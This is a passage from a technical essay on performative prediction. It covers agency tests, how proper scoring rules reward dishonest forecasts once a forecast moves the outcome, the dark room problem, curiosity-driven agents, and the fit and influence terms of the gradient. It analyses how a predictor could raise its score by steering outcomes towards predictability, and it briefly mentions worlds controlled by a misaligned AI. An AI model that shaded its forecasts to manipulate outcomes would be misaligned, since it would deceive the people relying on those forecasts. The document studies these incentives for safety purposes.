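So far the modeller has assumed that the forecast is a decision and the score is a utility. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to test such assumptions by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

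Their main example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right on slippery ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70; if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to choosing left. This switch is evidence that the mouse chooses a direction because of the consequences.

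Further experiments can show which consequences matter to the mouse. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to the cheese. If its choice had no effects at all, it would have no reason to respond to anything.

The test's result depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the system. A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the published forecaster left out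 the score, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the system values the bank run for its own sake.

For a predictor trained on fixed labels, the test has a different result for the outcome than for the score. Suppose depositors reacted to published forecasts in the opposite way from how they really do. Retraining the forecaster on the same archive of past banks would produce the same network, because the recorded outcomes and the scores would be the same. Any influence the network later has on bank runs is therefore not goal-directed in this sense. If the forecaster were instead trained on scores from outcomes observed after its forecasts were published, the same change in depositors could lead to a different network.

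However, if the logarithmic score were doubled whenever a run occurs, retraining on the archive would favor a network that reports higher probabilities, because the doubling would change how each report affects the score. The predictor and its training process together are therefore an agent with the score as its utility, even though they don't steer the outcome. This weakens the broadest claim that prediction has no goal, but supports the narrower claim that a predictor trained this way has no stake in whether bank runs occur.

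The finished network is harder to classify. Its parameters no longer change, but a language model might still revise its forecast after reading that depositors' habits have changed. That alone wouldn't show that it was trying to influence them, since an honest forecaster would also revise its number if a run had become more likely. The experiment in which actions have no effects can distinguish the two cases. If nobody read or scored the forecast, an honest forecaster's number would still follow the bank's prospects, but a network that chose its answers only for their effect on the score would have no incentive to give one number rather than another.

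## What a scoring rule rewards when the forecast changes the outcome

A causal influence diagram can show that a forecaster could gain by changing an outcome, but not which outcome would score better or by how much. To work that out, let f(p) be the chance of the event after the newspaper publishes the forecast *p*. This chance is the same for every *p* if depositors ignore the newspaper, but changes with *p* if they react to it. When the forecaster could not influence the event's probability *q*, the expected score was S(p, q). Now it is S(p, f(p)), where *p* appears in both arguments, and the score-maximizing report is whichever *p* makes this largest.

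Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat f as the predictor's belief about how its answer will affect the outcome. They assume that the predictor knows f and that the person who chose the scoring rule does not. Whether training produces a network that finds the score-maximizing report is a separate question that depends on the training procedure.

### Forecasts that are still correct after publication

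A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p. For the newspaper's bank, Oesterheld and colleagues use

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted term is zero when the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, so only these three forecasts match the chance of a run that results from them. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to a 24.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 80% leads to an 82.1% chance.

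Economists have long argued about whether such forecasts exist. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can defeat it. Herbert Simon and the pair Grunberg and Modigliani answered in 1954 with fixed-point theorems (Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). If the chance of a run, f(p), changes with the forecast p without sudden jumps, then at least one forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies f(p) = p. If the chance also always moves by less than the forecast does, there is only one such forecast.

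A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely, a possibility that *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers for an influential market forecaster. Suppose an alarming forecast of a bank run brings in a regulator who calms depositors, so that the probability of a run after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of zero then leads to a 60% chance of a run and a forecast of 100% leads to a 10% chance, but a forecast of 40% is correct because it leads to a 40% chance.

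Perdomo also shows that a learning algorithm can find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the public's reaction has jumps, if it can pick them partly at random. But Perdomo proves that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still have the highest loss available. In the bank example, 60% is an honest forecast, but it leaves readers with far more uncertainty than either of the other two.

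### The expected score as a curve

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question corresponds to a convex function G, whose graph bends upwards like a bowl. If g(p) is the slope of G at *p*, the expected score is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this the Savage representation, after the mathematician Leonard Savage. When *q* = *p*, the last term is zero, so G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes *p*. For any other *q*, the formula gives the height at *q* of the line that touches the curve at *p*. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so no report has an expected score higher than G(q), and reporting *q* achieves that score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the same picture for losses, with the curve upside down and the line above it.

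Suppose the newspaper's forecaster is trained on the quadratic score, which is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of both probabilities. This equals one minus twice the Brier loss. Its curve is G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², with slope 4p − 2. A forecaster who reports 0.9 when the chance is really 0.5 has an expected score of 0.82 + 1.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an honest report.

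At a fixed point, f(p) = p, so the expected score is G(p). Because G is strictly convex, it is highest at one of its ends, so the honest forecasts that score best are about nearly certain outcomes. The 60% forecast cannot be the best of the bank's three fixed points under any strictly proper rule, because 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and a strictly convex curve is lower there than at at least one of those two points.

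A rule with a flat G would avoid this, an idea that a reader raised in the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post behind the paper, but its slope would be zero and every report would get the same score. Even if G is a sloping straight line, S(p, q) = G(q), which doesn't depend on the report. The curvature that makes honesty the best policy when forecasting tomorrow's rain also makes some outcomes worth more than others once the forecaster can affect them.

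### Uncertainty and error

The logarithmic loss shows the two ways to improve a score most clearly. If the chance of the event is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected loss is the sum of two terms:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + D(q, p)

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is largest at *q* = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the forecast's error and is zero only for an honest report. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) derives both from the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that other proper rules have their own entropy and divergence. The Brier loss splits into the two terms found earlier, q(1 − q) for uncertainty and (p − q)² for error.

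A forecaster whose report moves *q* can reduce both the error and the entropy, whereas a weather forecaster can reduce only the error. In the earlier choice between forecasts of 80% and 30%, each of which would be accurate if reported, the 80% forecast scores better only because it leaves less entropy. A forecaster could also accept some error in exchange for a larger fall in entropy, as happens with the bank.

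### The bank run, step by step

With the quadratic score, the expected score for the bank is

S(p, f(p)) = 1 − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))²

The first subtracted term is the cost of uncertainty and the second is the cost of error. The table gives both for several reports.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Cost of uncertainty | Cost of error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
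| 0% | 8.1% | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.134 | 0.001 | 0.865 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, because the rule treats a probable run and a probable escape alike. A forecast of 100% has a higher expected score. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of one becomes 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The forecast scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. Compared with the honest 90%, the forecaster loses 0.006 because the forecast is slightly wrong and gains 0.078 because the outcome is less uncertain.

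If the predictor reported 94.6% instead, depositors would react to the milder forecast and the chance of a run would fall to 92.6%. The forecast would still be off by 2 percentage points, the outcome would be more uncertain, and the expected score would be 0.862.

To check that no other report does better, substitute f into the formula. The expected score becomes

−6p⁴ + 12.6p³ − 6.94p² + 0.394p + 0.838

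Between 0 and 1, the expected score has a small peak near *p* = 0.031 and is highest at *p* = 1. Predicting a run scores best only because of how these depositors behave. A confident prediction of a run would be right 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a confident prediction of no run.

Under the logarithmic score, reporting 100% is never worthwhile here, because the forecaster would lose infinitely many points in the 5.4% of cases without a run. The best report is about 97.3%, which is still dishonest because it makes the chance of a run about 93.7%.

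### Why an honest report is rarely the best one

Suppose the forecaster reports 91% instead of the honest 90%, and the chance of a run rises to 90.6%. The penalty for error would be about 0.00003, because it depends on the square of the small gap between the forecast and the actual chance. The penalty for uncertainty would fall by about 0.010, over three hundred times as much. Close to a fixed point, a slight exaggeration adds almost no penalty for error, while the change it causes in the outcome has its full effect on the score.

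Calculus gives the point where the exaggeration stops paying. Write f′ and g′ for the slopes of f and g. Setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

This holds for any best report strictly between 0 and 1. The left side is the report's inaccuracy. On the right, f′(p) is the forecast's influence, the rate at which the chance of a run changes with the report. The slope g(p) is the difference between the report's score if there is a run and its score if there isn't. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who has reported 90% gets 0.98 with a run and −0.62 without one, so a run raises the score by 1.6 points. The term g′(p) measures how sharply the rule penalizes errors.

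*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares this stake to a trader's. A trader who thinks there is a 90% chance of a run will pay up to 90 cents for a share that pays $1 if a run happens. If buying one more share at 91 cents would make a run more likely, the trader may accept a small loss on that share because it makes the trader's other shares more valuable.

The formula implies that an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if the influence or the stake is zero. Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, the stake is zero only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the rule is smooth and f is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied collection of smooth functions, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. The theorem does not cover the case where forecasts have no effect, or forecasts of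 0 or 1, which can be both honest and best. It also does not show how large the dishonesty will be.

They also prove that no choice of strictly proper rule avoids the problem. If the true probability always matches the forecast, so that f(p) = p, some extreme report scores higher than the honest report of 60%. Suppose instead that the probability is pulled slightly back towards 60%, for instance with f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. Only 60% is now a fixed point, and it scores 0.52 under the quadratic rule, while a report of 100% leads to a 96% chance and scores 0.92. The same construction works for any other strictly proper rule if the pull is weak enough. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a simpler two-outcome model, and proposed a class of rules to prevent it.

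### How inaccurate the best report can be

Let L be the forecast's largest influence on the event, so that changing the report by ten percentage points changes the chance of the event by at most 10L points. By the formula above, the inaccuracy of the best report is at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|. This bound is L/2 for the quadratic score and about 0.22L for the logarithmic score. The best report is therefore only slightly inaccurate when the forecast barely affects the event. This is reassuring about most single forecasts, but the influence could still add up over many of them.

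For the bank, L is about 1.25, so the quadratic bound of 62 percentage points is of little use. The influence at the chosen report, *p* = 1, is 0.265, which gives a tighter bound of 13 points. The actual error is 5.4 points.

The paper and the blog post test these bounds in simulations with linear functions f. For influences up to 0.5, the worst cases reach the bounds. With an influence of 0.25 and a single fixed point at 83.3%, the report with the highest expected quadratic score is 100%, but the event's probability after publication is only 87.5%. Under the logarithmic score, the worst error at that influence is about five percentage points.

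Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes, using the quadratic score and random linear reactions, and got results for 948 of the 1,000 worlds they generated. They measured inaccuracy as the straight-line distance between the reported list of probabilities and the true one. It averaged 0.10, about the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in their toy worlds. But influence in these worlds averaged about 0.56, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts that few people act on.

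A report can also be fairly accurate and still lead to a very different world from the one an honest forecast would produce. Suppose that after a report of p, the event's probability is f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for reports up to 80%, and 80% for higher reports. The only fixed point, and so the only honest forecast, is 80%. Under the quadratic score, however, the best report is zero, which makes the probability 2.4%. That report has an expected score of 0.952, compared with 0.68 for the honest forecast. A developer who checked only that the honest forecast was harmless would not have checked the outcome produced by the highest-scoring report.

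### Rules that come close to honesty

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on L can make the dishonesty as small as desired by choosing a curve whose slope grows exponentially, g(p) = e^(Kp) for a large K. Then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the best report is off by at most L/K. With K = 100, the best report for the bank is about 91.5%, and the chance of a run after publication is about 90.9%.

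The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the forecast. With K = 100, a small error near 67% is penalized about 17 million times as heavily as the same error near 50%. An AI system trained on such a score would have very little incentive to be accurate in the lower range, and nobody could pay a human forecaster that way. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same problem, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

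With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule gives the guarantee. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and those with the same value of G lie along curves, like contour lines on a map. Suppose that when the forecaster moves its report along one of these contours, the public's reaction shifts the true probabilities towards a higher G. The resulting error barely lowers the expected score, which is nearly flat in that direction, while the shift in the true probabilities raises it. A yes-or-no forecast can't move along a contour in this way. Choosing a different scoring rule changes the shape of the contours but doesn't remove them.

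This impossibility result rules out only making the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. For weak influence, the proof shows that an error of about 0.013 times L is unavoidable, although the true minimum may be higher. Some other proposed rules change the setup, for example by asking for more than one forecast.

### Predictable outcomes and good outcomes

Four different things are easy to confuse here: self-fulfilling forecasts, dishonest forecasts, a preference for predictable outcomes, and a preference for good or bad outcomes.

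The literature often calls any fixed point "self-fulfilling". A reader of the blog post objected that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true without fulfilling itself, because the sun would have risen anyway. One of the post's authors agreed that the everyday meaning probably requires at least two forecasts that would each come true, or nearly so. The bank's 90% forecast is honest, and it is also self-fulfilling in this everyday sense, because a forecast of 10% would have come true as well.

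A forecast is dishonest if it differs from the probability the forecaster expects after publishing it. The 100% forecast is dishonest because the forecaster expects a 94.6% chance. Dishonest forecasts can also score higher when raising the forecast makes the event less likely. In the example where the regulator calms depositors, the only honest report is 40%, but the quadratic score is highest at 42.5%, which lowers the chance of a run to 38.75%. Exaggerating the danger slightly improves the expected score because it makes the bank's survival more certain.

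A scoring rule can favor predictable outcomes even when every available forecast is honest. If the only choices are fixed points, a rule that treats the two outcomes alike gives a higher expected score to whichever fixed point leaves less uncertainty. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous whether or not they end in a fixed point. According to the blog post, the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones where humans are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. Forecasts would need far more influence than a newspaper's to bring that about, but the incentive would have the same form.

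The quadratic score depends only on the reported probability and whether a run occurred, not on what depositors lose, so this incentive is not a preference for good or bad outcomes. Suppose depositors reacted as strongly to reassurance as they now do to alarm, so that forecasting a 0% chance of a run left a 5.4% chance of one. Under the same rule, that forecast would be the best report, again with an expected score of 0.892, and the bank would probably survive.

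A rule that treats the outcomes differently can favor one of them, but it does so whether or not that outcome is good. Among honest forecasts, the strictly proper rule given by G(p) = p² always favors the one with the higher probability of a run, and the rule given by (1 − p)² favors the one with the lower probability. These rules are the negative Brier loss plus a one-point bonus for a run or for no run, like the earlier bonus for rain. If the designer of the newspaper's forecaster added even a tenth of a point to the quadratic score whenever the bank survived, the best report would move from a 100% chance of a run to about 3%. But the designer has to know beforehand which outcome is better, and the forecast would still be too low, since the actual chance of a run would be about 8%.

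## The dark room problem in theories of the predictive brain

A forecaster whose answers affect the outcome can raise its score by making the world more predictable. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar possibility in living creatures for more than a decade. Some hold that everything the brain does serves to reduce its prediction errors. Critics ask why, if that is true, people and animals don't find the most predictable place they can and stay there.

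### Prediction error and free energy

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the eyes, ears and rest of the body. The difference between the predicted signal and the actual signal is the prediction error. The brain can reduce this error by revising its model of the world or by acting to make the signals match the prediction. Someone who expects a cup on the table and sees none can stop expecting it or put one there. In the most ambitious versions, reducing prediction error accounts for emotion and motivation as well as perception and action.

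The free-energy principle, due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts the idea into mathematics. The surprise of a signal *o* for a creature with the model *m* is −ln p(o | m), which is the logarithmic loss applied to what the creature senses. A brain usually can't calculate this, because it would have to add up the probability of the signal under every possible cause. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than the surprise:

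F = −ln p(o | m) + D(guess, correct)

Here "guess" means the probabilities the brain currently gives to the possible causes of the signal, and "correct" means the probabilities it should give them under its model. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, again measures error, here the error in the brain's guess. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that perception lowers free energy by improving the guess, while the surprise stays fixed. The creature can only lower the surprise by changing its model or acting to change its signals.

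### The objection

In a dark, silent room, sensory signals hardly change, so prediction error soon falls almost to zero. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that a creature whose only aim is to minimize prediction error should therefore find such a room deeply satisfying. But people find it dreadful after a few hours.

Anyone in the dark room would get hungry and leave, but hunger is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who describes its course as "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A creature that foresees this perfectly has no prediction error to correct, so the theory has to explain why minimizing error would make it get up and eat.

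### Creatures that expect food and light

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the standard reply as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston distinguishes the entropy of sensory signals, H(s), from their average surprise under a creature's model, H(s | m). In a dark room the entropy is very low, but the average surprise can still be high if the creature expects light, food and movement.

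Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment and divides the rest equally among four everyday scenes. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of −ln 0.01, about 4.6, while each moment outdoors has a surprise of about 1.4. The signals in the dark have no uncertainty, but the model's error there is larger than the total surprise outdoors. Cave animals, whose models evolved in the dark, would find darkness less surprising than the outdoors.

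Thornton objected that which behavior minimizes surprise now depends on where the probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies of the signals the creature has received, it should go to the nearest dark room and stay there. In the example, a creature that learned from its stay would eventually give darkness a probability of 0.99, and its surprise would fall to 0.01. But if a theorist can choose the creature's probabilities freely, almost any behavior will minimize surprise under some model.

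Thornton illustrated this with camera robots at a football match where a pink elephant has wandered onto the pitch. All the robots minimize surprise, but their behavior depends on what they expect. A robot that expects images made of blobs does nothing, one that expects finely textured images searches the stadium until it finds a tartan flag, and one that understands football flees. Friston answered that evolution, or a designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark wasn't convinced, because someone first has to specify the environment and the period over which to average.

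The reply explains how an error-minimizing creature could leave the room, but only if the creature still expects light after a long stay in the dark.

### A value for information

Explaining why a creature avoids dull places does not explain why it looks for new ones, as *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out. The second reply deals with exploration. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that a creature minimizing its errors over a long period has to learn about the world, even if leaving the room increases its errors for a while. On this account, it chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) splits this quantity into two terms:

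expected free energy = expected cost of unpreferred outcomes − expected information gain

The cost is the average surprise of the outcomes under the probabilities that represent the creature's preferences. The information gain is how much the creature expects its beliefs to change.

For example, suppose the room has a penalty of 0.2 and teaches the creature nothing. The street has a penalty of 0.6, but going there would reveal which of two equally likely layouts the town has, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting the gain from the penalty gives the street a total of −0.09, which is lower than the room's 0.2, so the creature goes out. Once it knows the layout, the street's total rises to 0.6 and the creature does better in the room. With nothing left to learn, it would stay out only if its preferences favored the street.

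Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), by their co-author Beren Millidge, casts some doubt on this, arguing that expected free energy is only one way to extend free energy into the future, and not the most straightforward one. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that standard methods can infer a creature's future sensations without using expected free energy. If these two works are right, a creature could minimize free energy without being curious, and a theorist who wants a curious creature has to choose an objective that rewards curiosity.

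The length of the period matters too. Sun and Firestone ask in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, whether it is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also mention a terminally ill patient whose long-awaited trip is unlikely to improve many later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters. They don't count this as a failure, because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models.

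### Desires described as beliefs

In ordinary explanations, a thirsty person drinks because they want to quench their thirst and believe water will do so. Proponents of predictive processing try to explain the same behavior using only predictions. Klein (2020) writes in *Predictive Processing* that the theory's toolkit has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". On this account, the thirsty person predicts that they are drinking and then makes the prediction true. But they could also remove the prediction error by predicting that they will stay thirsty, which is often easier than finding water.

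To rule this out, the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" has to resist contrary evidence. But people revise it when they learn the water is unsafe or when they go on hunger strike. A theorist could add an exception for each case, but Sun and Firestone suspect the result would describe what people do without explaining it. They compare the move to the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such a claim is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) similarly calls the solutions proposed within predictive coding either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

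In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) accept that goals and predictions are not essentially different in their theory. They argue that creatures look for food during a famine because they make "optimistic predictions", such as expecting enough glucose. How firmly a prediction resists evidence depends on its precision, which is roughly the brain's confidence in it. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about the body. A child who expects to be brilliant at math may work towards that goal, but will lower the expectation after enough bad results. Van de Cruys and colleagues think this explains how goals form and dissolve, whereas the usual explanations take goals as given.

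This answer is better than a list of exceptions, but it uses precision to explain much of what desire used to explain. Sun and Firestone add in their rejoinder that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so an optimistic hermit and an optimistic sociable person would expect very different days. Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions worked by making themselves true, this person should drink more instead.

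Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the theory already has two distinct versions. Models based on optimistic predictions are meant to do without desires, but those based on expected free energy usually store preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the environment. An agent in the second kind of model can learn that everything around it is blue and still prefer red. Its preference guides its actions and doesn't change to fit the evidence, so Junker and colleagues conclude that the preference functions as a desire. That seems right, and it means that the models that best explain why a creature leaves the dark room do so by giving it a goal.

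### Predictors that can and cannot choose their inputs

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies the term "dark room" to AI, using it for any state in which an agent can keep collecting high rewards. Its example is a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to wash them again. This problem is broader than the original one, since the robot's reward has nothing to do with prediction. The comparison with the brain is closer for a system trained on the logarithmic loss, because its loss is the same quantity as the creature's surprise.

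As with the bank forecast, a network's average loss is the uncertainty of its inputs plus its own error. When developers train it on a fixed archive, its predictions don't affect which inputs it gets, so training can reduce only the error. If the next page is full of random numbers, the network has to predict that page however well it did on the one before, and it can't switch to more predictable inputs as an agent could by moving to a dark room.

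If the network's outputs affect its later inputs, it can also lower its loss by making those inputs easier to predict. Suppose a language model writes the first half of a document and is scored on how well it predicts the rest, which continues in the same style. It could fill its half with a single repeated word. A forecaster could give answers that lead its users to ask only easy questions later. Training rewards this behavior only if it credits the earlier outputs with the later scores.

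Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that seek predictable inputs. Their method alternates between training a model to estimate how surprising each input is and training the agent to act so that it receives less surprising ones. Without any reward for the task itself, the agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to escape enemies in a maze. These environments are full of disruption, so the agents had to act to keep their inputs predictable. If a safe, quiet corner had been available, the same reward would have favored staying there.

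Friston's reply to the dark room problem does not carry over to predictors trained only to fit data, even if a network trained on lively human text might at first find a dull world surprising. A creature can keep expecting light in the dark because evolution selected creatures for surviving and reproducing, not for fitting their recent signals. A creature that came to expect darkness and hunger would starve. A network faces no such penalty, and training only to fit data removes any expectation that the data contradict. If a network gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and all its inputs are dark, its loss is 4.6, and training will raise that probability until the loss is close to zero.

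Junker and colleagues discuss a simulation in which agents also learned their preferences from data, and came to prefer whatever they observed most often. In an environment with more obstacles than goals, they learned to seek out the obstacles.

After training, a network keeps fixed expectations in its parameters. A language model might give a low probability to the first few repetitions of a word, but it also predicts from the preceding text, so a long run of repetitions makes the next one easy to predict. Developers could add a lasting preference for varied inputs to a predictor's objective, but the system would then no longer be trained only to predict, and it would prefer some outcomes to others.

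### The noisy television

Curiosity research has the opposite problem. Since the early 1990s, researchers have encouraged agents to explore by rewarding them for prediction error, so that they visit places their models can't yet predict. An agent with this reward can get stuck in front of a television showing random static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that more learning doesn't fix this, because even a perfect model has an average error equal to the entropy of what happens next. The agent therefore seeks out the most random events. When they put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change channels, it learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some agents still succeeded after long training.

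Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern stayed fixed in the learnable half of the grid and changed at random on every visit in the other half. As an agent moved around, a model learned to predict the pattern in each cell. The table shows the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

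| What the agent was rewarded for | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| The fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Prediction error above an estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. Its model predicted the unchanging patterns there no better than a guess of a 50% chance of white for every pixel, which would give an error of 7.07. The most successful agent had a second network that estimated how much error would remain after learning, and it was rewarded only for error above that estimate. It spent about 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The grid is tiny and has no obstacles, which makes random movement unusually effective, but it isolates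 the effect of the reward well.

Rewarding information gain should also avoid the problem, since an agent learns nothing from pure noise, but in practice the agent has to estimate the gain from an imperfect model. The agent in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) explored well under this reward when its environment was predictable, but in a random environment it fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. The information term that Seth and colleagues rely on could therefore lead a real learning system to leave the dark room and fixate on noise instead.

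Curiosity can also affect whether an agent tries to survive. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that tells an agent when a video game has ended, so that dying only returned it to the start. Their agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and offered little prediction error. In the same games, an agent rewarded for low prediction error would have had an incentive to die and return to the start.

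## Which training procedures reward influence on outcomes

Finding the bank forecast with the highest expected score requires knowing how depositors would react to every possible forecast. Training starts without that knowledge and changes the network a little at a time. Two procedures can use the same scoring rule and the same published forecasts, yet one can produce an honest forecaster and the other a score-maximizing one, depending on how the developers calculate those changes.

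### Fit and influence in the gradient

Developers usually train a network by following the gradient of its loss, which gives the slope of the loss for each of the network's parameters. Write θ for the parameters, ℓ(y, θ) for the loss when the outcome is *y*, and P(y | θ) for the probability of that outcome once people are using the network. The expected loss after deployment is

L(θ) = Σ P(y | θ) ℓ(y, θ)

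where the sum runs over the outcomes. Because θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms:

∇L(θ) = Σ P(y | θ) ∇ℓ(y, θ) + Σ ℓ(y, θ) ∇P(y | θ)

In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), Izzo, Ying and Zou derive the same split. The first sum, here called the fit term, is the change in loss from changing the answers while the outcomes stay fixed. The second, the influence term, is the change in loss from shifting the outcomes while the answers stay fixed.

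Ordinary supervised learning computes only the fit term. The software treats each recorded outcome as a constant and calculates how a different answer would have changed the loss. For records of past banks, the influence term is zero because P doesn't depend on θ. If the records come from banks whose depositors had read the network's forecasts, the influence term is no longer zero, but the calculation still omits it. Everitt and colleagues saw a danger in training a stock-price predictor on prices that its own forecasts had moved. That danger therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data.

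For a single yes-or-no forecast *p*, with the event's chance after publication again written f(p), the expected Brier loss is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

Holding the chance fixed at *q*, the slope with respect to the forecast is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). Holding the forecast fixed, the slope with respect to the chance is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. The chance itself changes at the rate f′(p), so the full slope is

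L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The fit term, 2(p − f(p)), is zero only for an honest forecast. Because of the influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), an honest forecast rarely has the lowest loss.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of the event after publication is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. An honest forecast has to satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.2 and p = 0.4. To get the loss for any forecast, substitute f into the formula and collect the terms:

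L(p) = (0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p + p²) + (0.8 − 0.5p)p²

= (0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= 0.2 + 0.1p − p² + p²

= 0.2 + 0.1p

The fit term is 2(p − 0.2 − 0.5p) = p − 0.4, and the influence term is 0.5(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p. They always add up to 0.1. In the table, descending a positive slope lowers the forecast, and descending a negative slope raises it.

| Forecast | Chance after publication | Fit term | Influence term | Full slope | Loss |
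|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

A procedure that uses only the fit term raises any forecast below 0.4 and lowers any forecast above it. Full retraining also converges to 0.4. The forecast with the lowest Brier loss on a fixed set of outcomes is the frequency of the event in that set, so each new forecast equals the chance of the event that the previous forecast produced. A newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0 will then publish 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving the distance to 0.4 each time.

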